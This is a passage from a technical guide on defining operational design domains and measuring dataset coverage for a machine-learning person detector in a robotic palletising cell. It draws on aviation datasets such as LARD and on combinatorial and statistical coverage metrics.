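The table shows a possible result for the palletising cell. All the values are illustrative, and each attribute has four to keep the list manageable.

| Part | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Moving elements | Clothing | High-visibility vest; dark overalls; winter coat; white disposable coverall |
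| Moving elements | Head covering | None; cap; hard hat; hood |
| Moving elements | Posture | Upright; bending; crouching or kneeling; lying |
| Moving elements | Carried object | None; carton; broom or other long tool; empty pallet |
| Moving elements | Distance from nearest camera | Under 4 m; 4 to 6 m; 6 to 8 m; 8 to 10 m |
| Moving elements | Movement | Still; working on the spot; walking; running |
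| Moving elements | Number of people | One; two apart; two overlapping in the image; three or more |
| Scenery | Occlusion | None; up to a third of the body hidden; a third to two thirds; more than two thirds |
| Scenery | Background | Bare floor; stacked cartons; loaded AGV; pallet in reflective film |
| Environment | Lighting | Full; half; low sun through the loading door; emergency lighting |
| Environment | Dust or steam | None; light dust; thick dust; steam |
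| Sensor | Lens condition | Clean; dusty; wet; smeared |

Lens condition fits none of the three parts taken from PAS 1883, because it describes the camera and not the workplace. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026), which presents a method for planning city-driving datasets, includes the sensors in the description because they determine what a recording can show. The same applies here because a dirty lens can hide a worker, just as a carton can.

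Each value needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. Cappi and colleagues require parameters that a human can understand, with a numerical range or a fixed list of values. For instance, "half lighting" could mean 100 to 200 lux at floor level.

The team also has to translate conditions in the workplace into properties of the image, because the detector has access only to the image. Cappi and colleagues turned the position of an aircraft into the position and shape of the runway in the picture, and they suggest translating weather into brightness and contrast. For distance in the palletising cell, the translation is

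$$w=\frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where $b$ is the real width of an object that faces the camera, $d$ is its distance, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $w$ is the object's width in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shoulders half a metre wide cover 125 pixels at 4 metres and 50 at 10 metres. If the developers later halve the image resolution to save computing time, the 50 pixels become 25. The ODD in metres would be unchanged, but the detector's task would be harder.

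A list of separate attributes also leaves out how they depend on one another. Steam tends to come with a wet lens, and a person cannot run while lying down. Twelve attributes with four values each allow $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations, many of them impossible. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), proposes logical rules that exclude such combinations. Writing these rules is harder than listing values. Christensen, Köster and colleagues, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), call some of the relations almost impossible to define beforehand, for example where they depend on the weather, so they derive the relations from recordings.

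### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In their method, each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are the measured values, such as illumination and distance. The recorded points that define the ODD are called anchor points. Every anchor point makes the conditions around it count as partly covered, and this contribution is called its affinity. For a condition $x$ and an anchor point $x_i$ the affinity is

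$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

where the matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how far the anchor's influence reaches in each dimension. The affinity is 1 at the anchor point and falls towards 0 with distance. The total affinity combines all $N$ anchor points:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition belongs to the ODD if its total affinity reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a lighting level lies one kernel width (the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve) from a single anchor point. Its affinity is about 0.61, so the lighting level is outside the ODD. A second anchor point at the same distance would raise the total to $1-0.39^2$, or about 0.85, which is enough to include it.

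The method sets the kernel widths and the threshold automatically. It calculates the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchor points. Anchors in densely recorded regions get wide kernels, and isolated ones get narrow kernels. For the threshold, the method holds back some recorded conditions, computes their affinities and picks a value that would exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10%. A team can also mark conditions as outside the ODD, and the method shrinks the nearby kernels until the affinity at those points is low enough.

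The researchers tested this on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operational design domain (ODD) they knew. They used 622,110 anchor points for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the true ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The 10% limit applies to new conditions that arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

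A simpler approach is to enclose all the recorded points in the smallest convex shape, but that shape can include gaps in the data. In a test with a deliberately excluded region, it accepted 55% of the region's points. The kernel method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% after the researchers marked the region's points as outside.

For the palletising cell, the main concern is the conditions that the method leaves out. Nobody has recorded a person crouching in poor light there, so an ODD derived from the existing images would exclude that condition. If the team then checked its dataset against this ODD, it would find nothing missing, because the ODD was made from the same dataset. The ODD would cover a condition with only one or two recordings little better, because isolated anchor points get the narrowest kernels. The method should perhaps also remove unsafe conditions, but Christensen and colleagues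 point out that any that occur in the recordings stay inside the ODD. They present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

The method could be a useful check on the experts if the recordings come from outside the training set. A light meter and a dust sensor running in the cell for a year would record combinations of light and dust that nobody noticed on a site visit. The method best suits numerical attributes such as illumination, because its definition assumes continuous parameters, so clothing would need some other treatment.

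### Drafting an ODD with language models

The ODD Agent from Fraunhofer IKS is a group of language-model programs with separate jobs. Some inspect photographs from several cameras for layout, lighting, people, vehicles and places where someone could be hidden. Others search safety documents for information such as environmental limits and required response times. Another turns the user's remarks into entries in a fixed template. A coordinating program merges the results, checks them for consistency and marks empty or uncertain fields. The system records the source of each value, so a safety expert can see whether it came from a photograph, a document or a person.

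This is more useful to an assessor than a fluent description of the scene, because the expert can check and correct it field by field. But Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures for how often the entries are right or how many conditions experts had to add. Photographs taken on one morning would have the same limits as a visit that morning. An empty field is easy to notice, but the program cannot flag a condition that has no field in the template.

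The user's corrections can also introduce errors. In Fraunhofer IKS's example, a user corrects the description by saying that there is no sunlight because the operating area is indoors. In the palletising cell, this would be false whenever the loading door was open on a winter afternoon, and the mistake would appear in the finished ODD as a knowledgeable user's correction.

Experts are still the best starting point for a workplace ODD, because they can include conditions that no sensor has recorded. But they will leave out what none of them has seen or imagined, however careful they are. Sensor logs can reveal some of those omissions, and a language model can save time in gathering limits from standards and keeping the template consistent.

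### Turning attributes into data requirements

The ODD describes conditions, but someone still has to decide what the dataset must contain as a result. In a well-documented example from aviation, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public collection of images for detecting a runway from a landing aircraft. The ODD for the first version of the collection consists mainly of six ranges, which together define a cone of acceptable approaches.

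| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD. The runway had to have a standard pattern of stripes at its start and be fully visible, and the aircraft could be in the approach cone of only one runway. They also required clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Their process sends such restrictions back to the designers of the whole system for negotiation, so a limit of the image tool can restrict when an aircraft may use the system. If the palletising team cannot obtain images with steam, it may exclude steam from its ODD, but the plant must then keep the arm stopped during steam cleaning.

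The same researchers set four requirements for the data: a suitable source, completeness, representativeness and accurate labels. Their check of representativeness was only partly convincing, because they compared the training set with a test set that they assumed represented the ODD faithfully, which cannot reveal a gap common to both. They left the question of how well the synthetic images match real ones for future work.

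For the palletising cell, one requirement could look like this, again with invented figures:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A person crouching or kneeling in half lighting or less |
| Reason | About 1% of entries; workers clear jams on the night shift |
| Minimum | 300 entries by at least 20 people on at least 10 days |
| Limit on repetition | At most five images per entry and camera |
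| Label rule | Box around the visible parts; hidden share recorded |
| Evidence | Identifiers of all matching images |

The minimum is set in entries rather than images because a worker who crouches for 30 seconds in front of a camera running at ten frames per second would meet a minimum of 300 images, all showing one person in one set of clothes on one afternoon. Ducoffe and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing how many images to include per runway. With thousands, many would be nearly alike and the model might overfit, but a few dozen would be unlikely to include extreme positions. They chose a few hundred, with an average of about 451 per runway in the training set.

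No general rule gives the minimum number of examples for each condition. Rabe lists a sufficient number of examples per scenario as a quality criterion, but his work is a research plan and does not specify the number. For training data, a team can train on growing parts of the dataset and see whether more examples of a condition still reduce the misses. For test data, the minimum depends on the miss rate that the team has to demonstrate. Because a team cannot set a separate minimum for each of 16.8 million combinations, it can set one for every single value and for the combinations that the risk assessment identifies as dangerous, then use a coverage score to look for gaps among the rest.

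The team can also use the minimum to judge whether waiting for the images is realistic. People crouch in poor light about once every five hours, so collecting 300 examples would take 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks of round-the-clock operation. Kroth and colleagues rate how easily a team can plan recordings of each kind of condition. In city driving, they rate roads and the recording vehicle as easy to plan, but not the behaviour of other road users or temporary changes such as roadworks. In the palletising cell, the team can switch off half the lights at any time. It cannot schedule an unexpected visitor, but it can ask a colleague to act as one, wearing a winter coat.

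### Labelling people who are partly hidden

LARD's annotation rule is simple because its ODD excludes the difficult cases. Each label consists of the runway's four corners, all of which must be visible. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that such labels become unstable when something hides part of the runway. Real images taken from inside a cockpit can have hidden corners, although none of their synthetic images do.

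The palletising team cannot exclude hidden people in this way, because cartons and pallets will hide them every day. It needs a written rule that all annotators follow. A workable version would be:

- Draw the box around the visible parts of the body, including a lone hand or forearm.
- Record the share of the body that is hidden, using the four values in the ODD.
- If a person is completely hidden from one camera but visible to another, draw no box in the first image but record that the person was there.
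- If the annotator can identify the person only by looking at earlier frames, draw the box and mark it as uncertain.

Another team might draw the box around the whole body, including an estimate of the hidden parts. That would help a robot judge how much space the person takes up, but annotators would disagree more about where the box ends. Either choice can work if everyone uses the same one, but mixing the two would make the test results hard to interpret.

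The third rule keeps the test from missing the most dangerous moments, when all three cameras lose sight of someone at once. If annotators ignored people whom one camera could not see, the team would have no record of those moments.

### Tracing requirements to images

Tracing has to work in both directions, so that an assessor can find the images that meet each requirement and the part of the ODD to which each image belongs, or see that an image lies outside the ODD. Cappi and colleagues use this tracing to guarantee that the data cover the whole ODD and to remove undesirable data.

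Cappi and colleagues checked LARD more thoroughly for gaps in its coverage of the ODD than for images outside the ODD. They plotted the positions in the training set and found that these spanned the whole approach cone. Two years later, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared 12,212 training images with the six ranges and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside. This may be because Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches by adding Gaussian noise, which has no hard limits, to the middle of each range. Images outside the ODD may be harmless or even helpful in training, but in a test set they would mix results for conditions that the system has to handle with results for conditions that it does not.

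The check was possible only because LARD stores the aircraft's position and angles with its synthetic images, which make up the entire training set. LARD stores nothing about weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could not verify the requirement for clear daylight in the same way. The palletising team should therefore record the twelve attributes when it takes the images. A light reading taken on the day is far better than a guess from an image's brightness, which also depends on the camera's exposure. The team should record posture, clothing and occlusion for each person's box, because two people in one image can differ, and lighting and lens condition once for the whole image.

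The second version of the dataset, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), has better records. It keeps a scenario file with the aircraft's position and angles, the target runway, the date and the time, from which several tools can produce matching images. Images close to the limits are labelled separately, as "Extended ODD". The tools place the same runway a few metres apart, so a position near the edge of the cone can be inside with one tool and outside with another. The palletising cell has the same problem when a light reading is 99 lux and the limit is 100. With a tolerance band, whether an image counts would not depend on small measurement errors.

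The revision also corrected the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues found that the original cone led to unrealistic landings and that the data covered only airports with one runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. In the new ODD, some limits depend on others. For example, an aircraft may roll by up to 30° six kilometres from the runway but by only 10° close to it. After such a change, a team has to sort its existing images again, because some that were inside the old ODD may be outside the new one.

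### Splitting by person, site and day

Splitting data randomly between training and test sets can make a test unreliable even when the data meet every requirement. Suppose the palletising team shuffles all the frames of its videos and puts 80% into training. Any test frame that isn't the first or last in its video then has a $1-0.2^2$, or 96%, chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The detector would be tested mostly on frames that closely resemble its training data, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

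Dario and colleagues split the data by runway, with 22 runways in the training set and five others in the validation set, because images of the same runway were too similar for a random split. Bougacha and colleagues used a stricter split, by airport. Two runways at one airport share their surroundings, so under a split by runway a model could still benefit from having trained on images of the same airport.

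Workplace images look alike when they share a person, a site or a day. A worker often wears the same clothes and has their own way of bending down. A site has its own floor, lamps and camera positions, and on a given day the same pallets may stand in the same places for hours. The test set should therefore contain people, sites and days that are absent from the training and validation sets.

Separating all three at once leaves fewer images for training and testing. Suppose the team reserves a fifth of the people and a fifth of the days for testing, and the images are spread evenly across people and days. The training and validation sets can then use $0.8\times0.8$, or 64%, of the images, and the test set gets $0.2\times0.2$, or 4%. The remaining 32% show training people on test days or test people on training days, so they fit into neither group, but they can still help diagnose errors. If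 the detector does well on familiar people on new days but badly on new people on familiar days, the team probably needs to record more people. Planning the split before recording, for example by inviting separate groups of staff on separate days, wastes fewer images.

A team with only one cell cannot reserve a separate site for testing, so its test results apply only to that cell as it was during the recordings. A supplier that wants to sell the same detector to 50 plants should keep all data from some plants out of training and use it for testing.

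However the team splits the data, it has to check the minimum counts again in each part. Keeping all images of a person or a day together can easily put every crouching worker in the same part. A count over the whole dataset would not show this, just as it would not have shown the lack of gloves in the validation images at the dimension saw.

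## Measuring how well a dataset covers the described conditions

With minimum counts, the palletising team can check whether it has enough images of the conditions it singled out. For the rest of the dataset, it needs to measure both parts of coverage, representativeness and completeness. Much of the recent work on this comes from aviation. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), calls for test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but sets no numerical thresholds for either. The guidance concerns aircraft, but a robot builder can use the same calculations.

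### Choosing a target distribution

EASA treats data as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs, so that distribution has to be specified first. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at DLR (2026) propose an order of preference for its source. The first choice is records from real operation, followed by data from a representative simulation, then a statistical assumption with a physical justification, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the parameter stays marked as undefined. In every case, the engineer documents the source and the reasoning.

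A light meter in the palletising cell would record how many hours each kind of lighting lasts, but the target should describe entries. Emergency lighting may be on for very few hours, and yet people may come in more often during those hours because the machine has stopped. The team should therefore combine the meter's log with the times of entries. Suppose this gives 60% of entries in full lighting, 25% in half lighting, 10% in low sun and 5% in emergency lighting, while the dataset has 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%. (All figures for the cell are illustrative.)

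### Comparing the data with the target

The chi-squared test is a standard way to check whether observed counts fit a distribution, and EASA's guidance names it as one option. With $n$ images in $k$ categories, an expected share $p_i$ and an observed count $O_i$ for category $i$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(O_i-np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

With four categories and the usual 5% significance level, the test rejects the data if the statistic exceeds about 7.8.

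But the statistic grows with the size of the dataset even when the proportions stay the same. For example, a nearly perfect lighting dataset with shares of 61%, 24%, 10% and 5% has a statistic of 5.7 with 10,000 images, and it passes. With 20,000 images in the same proportions, the statistic is 11.3 and the dataset fails, although it is no less representative. Stefani and colleagues had this problem with 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data, where the test rejected every parameter, including one that matched its target almost exactly. Video adds to the problem because the test assumes independent observations, and hundreds of frames from one entry all show the same lighting.

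Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures that do not grow with the number of images. Cramér's V divides the chi-squared statistic by $n$ and takes the square root:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the expected shares $p_i$ with the observed shares $q_i$:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Both are zero when the data match the target exactly. The table works them out for the palletising cell's lighting.

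| Lighting | Expected share $p$ | Share of dataset $q$ | $p\ln(p/q)$ | $(q-p)^2/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 85% | −0.209 | 0.104 |
| Half | 25% | 10% | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Low sun | 10% | 4% | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| Emergency | 5% | 1% | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.192 | 0.262 |

The divergence is about 0.19, and V is the square root of 0.262, or 0.51. Stefani and colleagues propose the following bands as guidance for interpreting such values. No regulator has adopted the bands as limits.

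| Rating | Divergence $D$ | Cramér's V | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable with a rationale |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Mitigation or targeted sampling recommended |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Coverage argument weakened |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

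The lighting data are rated "moderate" by divergence but "fail" by Cramér's V. The study calculated V inconsistently, as its results on flight data show, and this may partly explain the different ratings.

The divergence is infinite if a condition with a positive expected share has no images, because the formula then divides by zero. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty category a minimum share, or floor, of one in a million. Suppose the palletising dataset had no images in emergency lighting and 86% in full lighting. With their floor, the divergence would be about 0.65, a "fail". With a floor of one in a thousand, it would be about 0.30, on the border between "moderate" and "poor". Because the floor can change the rating, a team should choose it before looking at the results.

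### Results on collision-avoidance data

The flight data came from simulations of two neural networks that advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Stefani and colleagues divided the range of each parameter into bins, usually 100. A parameter counts as representative only if every bin contains at least one data point and both measures are acceptable, for example "good" or better. Four of the eight parameters passed. The table shows one of these and three that failed.

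| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
| Own climb or descent rate | 64% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16, fail | 0.56, fail |

Relative altitude shows why a team has to check proportions as well as gaps. The data reached 90% of the bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the target was spread much more widely over a range of 2,800 feet either way. The target came from expert judgement, and Stefani and colleagues admit that it was too broad, since realistic encounters are concentrated at small altitude differences. The "fail" is therefore partly due to the target. The palletising team would face the same problem if it guessed the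 share of entries in emergency lighting.

The published V values also need care. When two distributions are close, the divergence should be about half of $V^2$. For the time to closest approach in the horizontal system, V is 0.0060, which implies a divergence of about 0.00002. The reported divergence is 0.0019, roughly a hundred times as large. The two figures would agree if the calculation had also divided the chi-squared statistic by the number of bins minus one, here 99, a step that is not in the study's formula for V. This is an inference from the numbers, but the extra division could change a verdict. In the lighting example, it would lower V from 0.51 to just under 0.30, so both measures would give "moderate". Until the discrepancy is explained, the divergence bands seem safer to use.

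Both measures also treat the attributes one at a time, so a dataset can match every target and still lack a dangerous combination. In the palletising cell, 6% of entries involve a crouching person and 15% take place in poor light. A dataset could match both figures with 79% upright people in good light, 15% upright in poor light, 6% crouching in good light and nobody crouching in poor light. The divergence would then be zero for both posture and lighting.

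### Values, pairs and triples

Completeness measures find that gap by counting combinations. For $n$ attributes with $v$ values each, the number of combinations of $t$ values from different attributes is

$$\binom{n}{t}v^t$$

*t*-way coverage is the share of all valid combinations of $t$ values that occur at least once in the dataset. The palletising cell has twelve attributes with four values each, which give 48 single values, $66\times16=1{,}056$ pairs and $220\times64=14{,}080$ triples. An image of one person has one value for every attribute, so it covers 12 single values, 66 pairs (one for each choice of two attributes) and 220 triples.

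The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has contributed much to combinatorial testing, the branch of software testing that uses these counts. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues worked out how much coverage simple test strategies achieve. The table applies their formulas to the palletising cell, ignoring impossible combinations for now. The third column is for a set of four images that together show every value once. The fourth is for a set of 37 images, which the team produces by starting from one ordinary scene and changing one attribute at a time.

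| | One image | Four images, every value once | 37 images, one change at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values (48) | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs (1,056) | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| Triples (14,080) | 2% | 6% | 16% |

A dataset of four images can thus contain "every value in the ODD" while missing three quarters of the pairs of values. A claim of complete coverage means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to values, pairs or triples. For aircraft, EASA's guidance anticipates coverage of pairs.

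Stopping at pairs or triples of conditions makes sense only if most failures need just a few conditions to occur together. Kuhn and colleagues write that the number of additional faults falls rapidly for combinations larger than pairs, but their evidence comes from conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep-learning systems under combined disturbances, describes the claim that most failures need only a few conditions as an assumption of the method. This assumption is plausible for a person detector but not established.

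The need to cover pairs of conditions is also open to dispute. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 planted faults in five programs, in which changing one thing at a time found as many faults as two methods that used more tests. For learned detectors, however, the night-time braking tests suggest that pairs do matter, because the effect of clothing depended on the lighting.

Coverage of pairs also has two common definitions, which can give very different figures for the same data. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four tests of four on-off variables include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so the "total" coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of variables have all four of their value pairs in the tests, so the "simple" coverage is 33%. Total coverage is easier to interpret for image data, but the list of missing pairs is more useful than either percentage.

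Someone also has to assign the attribute values to each image, and for rare conditions even a low rate of labelling errors can hide a gap. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of the 9,950 upright people in the original palletising dataset as crouching, they would add about 100 false examples to 50 real ones. Automatic labelling makes the checks practical on large collections but does not remove this risk. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used labels from a large vision-language model to train a small model to label driving scenes by type of conflict, and they warn that the small model's accuracy depends on the quality of those labels. A person should look at every image counted as an example of a rare combination.

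### Removing combinations that need no data

Some of the 1,056 pairs in the palletising cell cannot occur, such as "lying" with "running". The team should remove these from the total, because otherwise coverage can never reach 100%. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that includes this step. An engineer merges related parameters where possible, works out how the rest depend on one another, removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, divides the remaining ranges into bins, and lists every combination of bins that has no data.

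They tried it on the vertical collision-avoidance system, again with 1.97 million rows of data. Before the removals, the data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. The removals cut the number of combinations to 76,416, and coverage fell to 2.6% because most of the covered combinations were among those removed. Low coverage was likely because the simulations had not been designed for it, but the result still shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its completeness.

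The steps that reduce the number of combinations deserve as much scrutiny as the coverage score. The 192,000 combinations were what remained of about 55 million after the researchers set aside the previous advisory and the other aircraft's climb rate. That aircraft flew level in all their simulations, so even 100% coverage would not have included encounters with a climbing aircraft. The researchers also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart, because they considered these non-critical. This is a weaker reason than physical impossibility, since a wrong advisory might bring the aircraft back together. In the palletising cell, the team can safely exclude combinations in which a person lies down and runs at the same time. It should be slower to exclude cases in which a person stands still at the edge of the monitored area, because that person may start walking.

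The width of the bins also affects measured coverage. If "half lighting" ran from 20 to 400 lux, images at 350 lux would cover it, and the gap at 30 lux would disappear from the list. Very narrow bins create too many combinations to fill. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins where a parameter has more influence on safety, although in their trial they used a constant width for each parameter.

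A combination is covered if the dataset has at least one data point for it, but the detector may still fail there, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Weights and comparisons between datasets

One image of a crouching person in emergency lighting is too little for training or testing. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, address this with *k*-projection coverage, which requires more images of more important conditions. Experts give each attribute value a weight. The number of images required for a combination of $k$ values is normally the product of their weights. The coverage is then

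$$\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_g\min(n_g,w_g)}{\sum_g w_g}$$

where $g$ runs over all permitted combinations of $k$ values, $n_g$ is the number of images of combination $g$ and $w_g$ is the number required.

Suppose the palletising team weights upright people and good light at 10 each, and crouching people and poor light at 20 each. The original dataset then scores as follows.

| Combination | Required | In the dataset | Counted |
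|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 100 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Upright, poor light | 200 | 950 | 200 |
| Crouching, good light | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Crouching, poor light | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 10,000 | 350 |

The score is 350 out of 900, or 39%, whereas unweighted pair coverage would be three out of four, or 75%. Another 9,000 images of upright people in good light would not raise the score, so there is no incentive to pad a dataset with easy recordings. The score depends on the weights, which experts choose using their judgement.

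Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that finds which new image would increase coverage the most. In a small driving example with six attributes, such as weather and the number of lanes, they started with five images and generated six more in a simulator. The eleven images covered every possible pair of attribute values, although the attributes allow 72 full combinations. The tool's suggestions need checking. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give "sunny with snow and a rainbow" as an example of what such a calculation may propose, and advise filtering the proposals by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to record.

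In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) use the same capped count to judge whether a planning program for automated cars has had enough training in a given kind of scene. They multiply coverage by one minus a score for the scene's complexity, and report that the product correlates with the planner's performance. This is encouraging, but complex scenes would be harder regardless of coverage, so the correlation does not show how much coverage contributes.

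A supplier that moves its detector to a new plant needs to know which combinations occur there but not in the training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for such comparisons. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this set-difference coverage as the number of combinations found only in the new data, divided by the number of all combinations in the new data, so a lower value is better. If recordings from the new plant contain 800 different pairs and the training data lack 120 of them, the value is 15%, and the supplier can record or test those 120 pairs first.

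The measure doesn't require a complete ODD, but it cannot detect combinations missing from both datasets. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* states that the measure could have predicted the outcome of one transfer between datasets. That outcome was already known, and explaining it is easier than predicting a new one, so the supplier should still test the detector in the second plant.

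### Geometric measures

For numeric attributes, such as illumination and distance, a team can treat each image as a point and measure how much of the permitted space the points fill. Stefani and colleagues review three such measures in their study of completeness.

The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around all the points, can include regions with no data, as Christensen and colleagues found when they derived an ODD from recordings. New points inside the hull do not raise the score, and the hull becomes impractical to calculate when there are many attributes.

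Another option is to draw a sphere around each point and add up the volumes. A larger radius gives a higher score from the same data, and the score can exceed 100% because regions where spheres overlap count more than once.

A density estimate places a smooth bump on every point and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where images are plentiful and low where they are scarce. It works better with many attributes and is the most useful of the three methods for the palletising cell's light levels and distances. Counting combinations remains better for clothing or carried objects, which have no natural distances between their values.

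### Measures inside the network

All the measures so far depend on a list of attributes that may be incomplete. Other researchers measure coverage inside the detector. A neural network is made up of many units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for a given image. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers check that the tests run every line of a program. Surprise adequacy compares the pattern of outputs for a test image with the patterns for the training images. The further apart they are, the more surprising the image, and a good test set is supposed to include images at many levels of surprise.

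Neither measure needs anyone to label posture or lighting, and both could respond to a difference that nobody had thought to put in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues doubted on principle that high scores go with finding more faults. A programmer gives a line of code its purpose, but nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron, so it is unclear what activating one has tested. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, cites a later evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably go with finding defects, so it judges a test set by the failures it exposes. Neuron coverage may be unreliable because a distorted image can activate new neurons without resembling anything the system will meet.

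Supporters have replied in several ways, including by refining the measure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, a method that counts combinations of neuron outputs instead of single ones. This count is finer, but the objection that the neurons have no assigned meaning still applies.

Another response is to measure coverage outside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* also describes CIT4DNN, which works with the latent space of a generative model, a compressed numerical description of possible inputs. It divides this space into regions and generates varied test inputs that cover combinations of them. Set-difference coverage instead compares datasets. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) acknowledges that coverage metrics ran into difficulties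 inside learning algorithms, but says that work with set-difference coverage on images of handwritten digits has refuted earlier criticism of combinatorial measures. It concedes that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. Handwritten digits are far simpler than a factory floor, so this work does little to show whether the measures are useful for person detectors.

Sahu and Carlan use neuron patterns more practically, as one of several ways to find new test images, alongside *k*-projection coverage and added noise. A stop-sign detector and a program that marks railway tracks in images both performed worse on the extended test sets, which they take as evidence that the new images reveal weaknesses. However, their process keeps new images because they lower the performance score, so a drop was almost guaranteed. The drop does not show that neuron patterns find more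 faults than choosing the same number of images at random, which is the comparison an engineer would want.

For the palletising cell, the team could reasonably use these scores to pick images for a closer look. It should not offer them to an assessor as evidence of coverage, because an assessor cannot relate "92% of neurons activated" to any condition on the shop floor. Stefani and colleagues caution, however, that covering the ODD does not guarantee coverage of the network's internal representation, where quite different scenes can have similar representations. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary.

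### Natural and balanced proportions

Representativeness and completeness conflict, because a dataset in natural proportions contains few rare cases even when it is collected perfectly. Yildiz and colleagues note that the imbalance in driving data often comes from "true event frequency rather than collection bias". In the palletising cell, suppose that a person is lying down in one entry in 1,000, that emergency lighting is on in 5% of entries, and that the two are unrelated. They would then coincide once in 20,000 entries, or once in 1,000 hours of operation. A team that recorded natural entries for a month would probably have no example of a worker lying on the floor in emergency lighting, even though that worker may well be the person who most needs the safety function.

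Recording equal numbers of images in all four kinds of lighting would solve this by supplying plenty of each, but it would move the proportions away from the target of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The divergence would be 0.35, which is "poor". The original dataset scored better, at 0.19, even though only 1% of its images were in emergency lighting. A team that tried only to lower the divergence would therefore discard images of the rarer kinds of lighting, which are the ones it needs most.

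The DLR researchers assess representativeness first, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. They then look for missing combinations, and if there are any, the team adds data and starts again. With few attributes, this may eventually produce a dataset that passes both checks, but in a dataset with many rare combinations, each round of additions would disturb the proportions again. Stefani and colleagues recognise the tension between the two checks, noting that treating all combinations equally can direct effort towards improbable ones. They would let a team exclude very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. That may suit rare aircraft encounters, but it would be a poor rule for the palletising cell if it excluded the worker on the floor.

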